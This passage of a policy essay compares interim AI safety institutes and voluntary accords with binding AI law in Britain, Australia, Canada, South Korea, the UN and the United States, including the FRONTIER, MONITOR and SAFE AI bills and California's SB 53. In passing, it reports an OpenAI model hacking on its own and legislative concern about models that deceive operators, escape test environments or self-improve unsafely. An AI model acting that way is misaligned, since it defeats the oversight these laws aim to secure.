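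Narayan made a related argument in October 2026, using an example from the Industrial Revolution. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The history supports his government's position less than he implied. The factory laws came before the inspectors, and the Act of 1833 gave the inspectors power to enter mills and enforce the rules. The AI Security Institute has experts but no comparable law to enforce.

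Critics think the existing arrangements fall short, and some suspect that ministers point to the AI Security Institute when they have no law to offer. In a parliamentary debate in June 2026, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A week after the King's Speech, an MP asked how the government was ensuring that companies developed AI responsibly. Narayan listed the AI Security Institute first, followed by a private market in AI checks and regulation "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, likewise praised Britain for avoiding "unnecessary red tape" and then called the AI Security Institute a huge advantage (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*).

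Such answers don't prove that the institute prevented a law, because a government with neither an institute nor a bill would have pointed to something else. The pessimists have better evidence in a *Guardian* report, relayed by Constantin, that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If so, the voluntary arrangement has become a reason to keep things voluntary, and that reason gets stronger as the institute's work becomes more valuable. This is close to Pierson's idea of path dependence, with access to models as the asset that would be lost by switching.

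The fate of the 2024 bill fits neither reading very well. The institute was already running when ministers promised the bill, and its existence had not yet become an argument against legislation. The American government changed soon afterwards. Britain's dependence on American developers would have worried ministers even without an institute, although they would have had less to lose.

### Australia

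In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. On the same day it published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, nine of them essentially the same as the proposed mandatory ones. Companies could practise following the rules before they became law, much as optimists about interim institutions recommend.

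In October 2025, new guidance reduced the voluntary guardrails to six practices. On November 25 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute, and a week later its National AI Plan set aside the proposed mandatory guardrails in favour of existing laws. The institute was to help identify gaps in those laws.

This sequence looks more like replacement than Britain's does, because the government proposed binding guardrails first and announced the institute as it dropped them. But the institute had not started work, so its work cannot have weakened support for the guardrails. At most, the announcement made the decision to drop them easier to present. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the guardrails until they had reviewed the gaps in existing law.

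### Canada

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act went to Parliament in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems and created a commissioner to help enforce the rules. In September 2023, with the bill still in committee, the government published a voluntary code for generative AI, which it described as a temporary measure until the law took effect.

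The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Eight weeks later, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended Canada's pending AI bill. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said he would not bring the bill back in its old form and wanted less emphasis on regulation.

The institute was too new to have affected the outcome. The bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, and critics complained that it left too many important details to later regulations. The voluntary code is a better example for pessimists. It was meant to give way to a statute, but it had no end date and remained unchanged when the bill failed.

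### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, inside a state research centre. A month later, its National Assembly passed an AI law that combined 19 separate bills. The Assembly had been considering such bills for about four years, so the institute can hardly have produced the law. The institute did benefit from the law, which gave it a statutory basis.

The law took effect in January 2026. Developers must label AI-generated content, and those whose models exceed a threshold of computing power must assess and reduce risks. Companies that supply high-impact systems, for example in health care or lending, have further duties. The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

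A big developer could easily pay that fine, but the law also created duties that officials can enforce with orders. South Korea is a counterexample to the claim that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI, though its law is so mild that it provides little evidence of how developers would react to a strict one.

### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations is assembling evidence before governments have agreed on any rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report for a meeting of governments. Under its mandate, its work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel does not test models and has no right to see unreleased ones, so it must rely on what companies, academics and the national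 institutes publish.

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on December 31, before that deadline. A year is very short for a treaty, but governments could agree on a declaration in that time. Burnham wants one, which he calls the Manchester Compact, from the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The business committee has asked for evidence on a full AI safety convention in the same year.

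### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed a smaller agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, two weeks before Guterres spoke. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

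This is about as soft as a written norm can be on Abbott and Snidal's scale. It is arguably less demanding than the 2024 Seoul promises, in which each company at least committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a developer decide when outsiders may test its model, a decision the British institute has had to negotiate since 2023.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. This matters less for Google and Meta in the EU than elsewhere, because the AI Act applies to their general-purpose models whether or not they sign anything. Britain's institute still relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

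## AI bodies in the United States

The American AI safety institute opened in the same month as the British one, but with far less money, and its purpose changed more abruptly. By December 2026, no federal law had given it power over AI companies. The White House still had considerable informal influence over which models companies released, and members of Congress had drafted three bills that would turn some of that influence into legal powers. California passed a binding law in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one.

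### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute became part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and had no statute of its own. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government for testing, concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess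 foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. It still relied on voluntary agreements for testing, as the institute had under Biden.

In September 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published a report that they were less capable and less secure than American models. Anyone could download the DeepSeek models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent. Pessimists would expect testers to be tougher on companies whose cooperation they don't need, but rivalry with China explains the criticism at least as well.

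Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the full $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, despite having a far smaller budget and staff than the British institute.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the announcement caused a remarkable shift in the policy debate, most visibly among Trump administration officials. They had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

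The administration reportedly considered making reviews of new models mandatory, then dropped the idea. Trump was due to sign an order making the reviews voluntary on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed an order on June 2.

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes the procedure. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency first develop benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. They then write a framework that lets a developer submit such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen their own defences. The developer and the agencies can choose these partners together.

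None of the three agencies houses CAISI, which had been testing models for nearly two years. Optimists expect a government that wants more oversight to build on its existing staff, but here the White House gave the leading roles to others.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in August, but it was still unpublished on September 10, so outsiders could not check whether a company was following it. In the forestalling model, citizens who cannot judge a voluntary offer may accept one that is worth much less than it appears.

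The voluntary order did not satisfy people who already wanted a law, at least in its first days. Some campaigners treated it as a starting point for legislation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called early government access a positive step and asked Congress to make it mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but said he "would go farther". In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems.

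### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The accord contained four commitments but set no dates for them.

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The task force is unusual for an interim institution because it has senior officials instead of technical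 staff.

Some reports said the task force has a term of 120 days, but the Associated Press did not mention one, and the term remains unconfirmed. If the reports are right, the task force will expire on February 1, 2027, the day after the last deadline it has agreed with the companies.

Those deadlines came out of a meeting between the task force and the six companies, and the White House published them on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

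| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

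The dates improve on the September text because deadlines make promises easier to check. If a company has no auditor on January 1, journalists can report it. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor to examine one narrow question and still keep its promise. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, much as members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme decided for themselves how much waste to cut.

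### Pressure without a statute

Formally, any company could refuse all of this, and a clause in the June order bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Yet the government reportedly placed export controls on one of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to stagger a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does.

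Export controls are binding law, though Congress did not write them to supervise AI safety. A request to delay a release is not binding, but a company that has seen a competitor come under export controls may find it hard to refuse, especially if it also sells to the government. The White House's request in September that two developers withhold new models from British testers put similar pressure on those developers.

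The administration seems to have obtained more than companies were willing to give, which complicates the pessimists' claim that a government can't do this without a statute. But its leverage is unreliable, because a president can apply it to one company and not another, or stop applying it altogether. The public may also never learn what officials asked for.

Companies also have reason to dislike the arrangement. They have no published standard to consult, and an informal request gives them no decision they can easily challenge in court. In 1926, a federal judge who ruled for the Zenith radio company raised a similar objection to an official dividing airtime without a standard from Congress. A developer might prefer a fairly strict law to informal pressure because the law would also limit what officials could demand. Salop and Scheffman's model leaves out this motive because it covers only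 the costs that a rule imposes on rivals.

### A statute for CAISI

On June 25 the House science committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, an increase of $480 million over six years, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

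The unanimous vote suggests that members of both parties valued the centre, though one would also expect unanimity on a bill that places no requirements on companies. The same committee approved several other bills that day that would mainly produce voluntary guidelines or programmes.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan went further in a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published on June 4. It would formally establish CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that CAISI would license private auditors and receive reports of serious incidents. These powers would have made it a regulator of sorts. But the draft also included the three-year override of state AI laws, and groups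 representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed it. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of the override.

### Senator Cantwell's change of position

In early 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The principles she published in October would make testing mandatory. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, and government testers and outside groups would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards, and developers would have to report incidents, including any unsafe self-improvement by a model without human instruction.

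A committee aide told Roll Call that, for example, government testers with national security expertise could check whether a model helps to design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside specialists could check whether it deceives its operators or escapes from a test environment. The principles left enforcement open, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

Optimists can point to Cantwell, a legislator who moved from a voluntary standard to a binding one within a year and kept the same agency at the centre. It is less clear why she changed her position, since Roll Call notes that safety concerns had grown sharply in the months between the two proposals. That would have given her a reason to move whether or not NIST had a testing centre.

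### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the frontier-model part of their programme as a separate bill on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. Trahan published a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

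Every large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had done so. Because a company could pass this audit by following a bad plan, very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough.

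The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company, after giving written reasons.

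Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the size and probability of both into account. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass easily. The test therefore allows more risk from more useful models. In 1962, by contrast, nuclear regulators set a fixed limit on the radiation dose a person at the site boundary might receive after an accident, regardless of how valuable the plant's electricity was.

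Two other provisions could weaken the bill. The department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Verifiers, whom the developers choose and hire, would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill would, however, require conflict-of-interest rules and an annual official study of whether verifiers are independent enough.

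### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two stricter proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
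| What a developer needs before release | A published report on the model | Government approval | A model that meets federal safety standards |
| How the government stops a model | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Refusing approval | Order from the Secretary of Commerce |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Under SAFE AI, CAISI would have gone within three years from asking companies for access to being able to limit how fast their models gain abilities. It could also require specified levels of human oversight, and could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

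CAISI has a smaller or less certain role in the other bills. FRONTIER's July text gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to make rules and license verifiers, although the June draft it was based on gave similar work to CAISI. The centre's staff might well move to the new office, as radio officials did in 1934.

The choice between private and government testers depends partly on how much testing is needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a proposal for required tests, argues that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If each developer released four models a year and each model took one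 team six weeks to test, the work would total 120 weeks, enough to occupy two to three teams all year. Releases tend to bunch together, and each team would need specialists in several fields, but the task is not obviously too large for a government.

Funding would still be a problem, because a centre with $20 million a year would compete for those specialists with the companies it was testing.

### When the duties would start

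Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. Lutnick had renamed the institute just over 18 months before the draft appeared.

FRONTIER's most important duty, hiring a verifier, could start even later. Under the July text, the department has 180 days to write licensing rules. A very large developer must hire a verifier within a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client. If the department used all 180 days and took another three months to license such a verifier, developers would have until about 21 months after enactment to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so if no suitable verifier applied, the duty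 would never begin.

An interim institution could shorten these delays. If CAISI had already published its test methods and worked with several outside evaluators, the department could license those evaluators quickly. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by December 31 might also be the first to apply for licenses. This would help the law start sooner, but the government could end up licensing auditors the companies had picked themselves.

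### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a strict bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. At the same time, he announced that a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment would help the state develop a better approach.

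Their final report came out in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that companies report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on the group's work to write a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed the first.

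| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers publish one and follow it | The same |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
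| Employees who raise concerns | Protected | Protected |
| Highest penalties | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The maximum penalty for a first offence fell from $20 million to $1 million for a model that took $200 million of computing to train. SB 53 added some duties, including publishing a report with each new model and regularly sending the state a summary of the risks from models that a company uses internally. It also kept a computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, although Newsom had complained about focusing on the largest models and the experts had advised against relying on computing power alone.

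Most of the experts' main recommendations became law within four months of their report. The exception was outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

The legislature passed a strict bill, but Newsom had already rejected it when he called on the experts, so their work cannot have defeated it. The weaker law that followed is therefore less support for the pessimists' view than it first appears. The advisory group may have made the veto easier to defend, as Australia's new institute made it easier for ministers to drop their guardrails. It also gave the governor and Wiener a text they could both accept. Without the group, California might have passed a similar law anyway, or had another year of deadlock.

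### From California to Congress

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois also passed laws built on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June congressional draft's rules on reviewing and updating safety plans "closely track the state laws".

The July text of FRONTIER repeats SB 53's main definition almost exactly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. As in California, developers would send the government summaries of risks from internal use every three months unless they agreed on another schedule.

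In other respects the federal bill is tougher. It brings back the annual audits that California dropped and shortens the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The maximum penalty is still $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost $30 million.

Federal proposals grew stricter in the year after SB 53, and MONITOR and SAFE AI go beyond the vetoed bill by requiring government approval or testing by government staff. If anchoring were strong, the light state laws should have limited what federal legislators proposed. Optimists can fairly say that the state laws supplied a starting text and did not set an upper limit. But these are only proposals, and the bargaining that weakens bills has barely begun.

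The federal position on whether to override state AI laws has also changed. In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three bills on offer in December would override stronger state laws.

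### Incidents and an election

The timing of this activity fits the third view best. CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models since 2024, and the mandatory bill from Hawley and Blumenthal had existed since September 2025, but most of the other serious federal proposals came after Mythos. Baeza Garcia reported that the July shutdown bill followed a hack by an OpenAI model acting on its own. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October the Republican chairman of the House energy and commerce committee also supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

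Voluntary measures do not seem to have calmed campaigners for a law. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing a summer of incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. They called the companies' voluntary transparency a step forward that would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. These groups exist to press for regulation, so their letter is weak evidence about the wider public. But it does count against a simple version of forestalling, in which campaigners give up once companies offer voluntary measures. The letter predates the September accord, whose effect on campaigners may take longer to appear.

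Congress's inaction is better evidence for the pessimists. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). During the same months, the White House dropped mandatory reviews, wrote a voluntary framework and prepared a voluntary accord, so Republican leaders could tell worried voters that something was happening. But Congress passes few bills of any kind, and disagreement over state laws was already holding up AI legislation before the accord existed.

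The election now matters more than any of this, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3 will lapse, so the sponsors of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. By then the six companies should have hired their auditors, and opponents of the new bills can ask for time to see whether the audits work.
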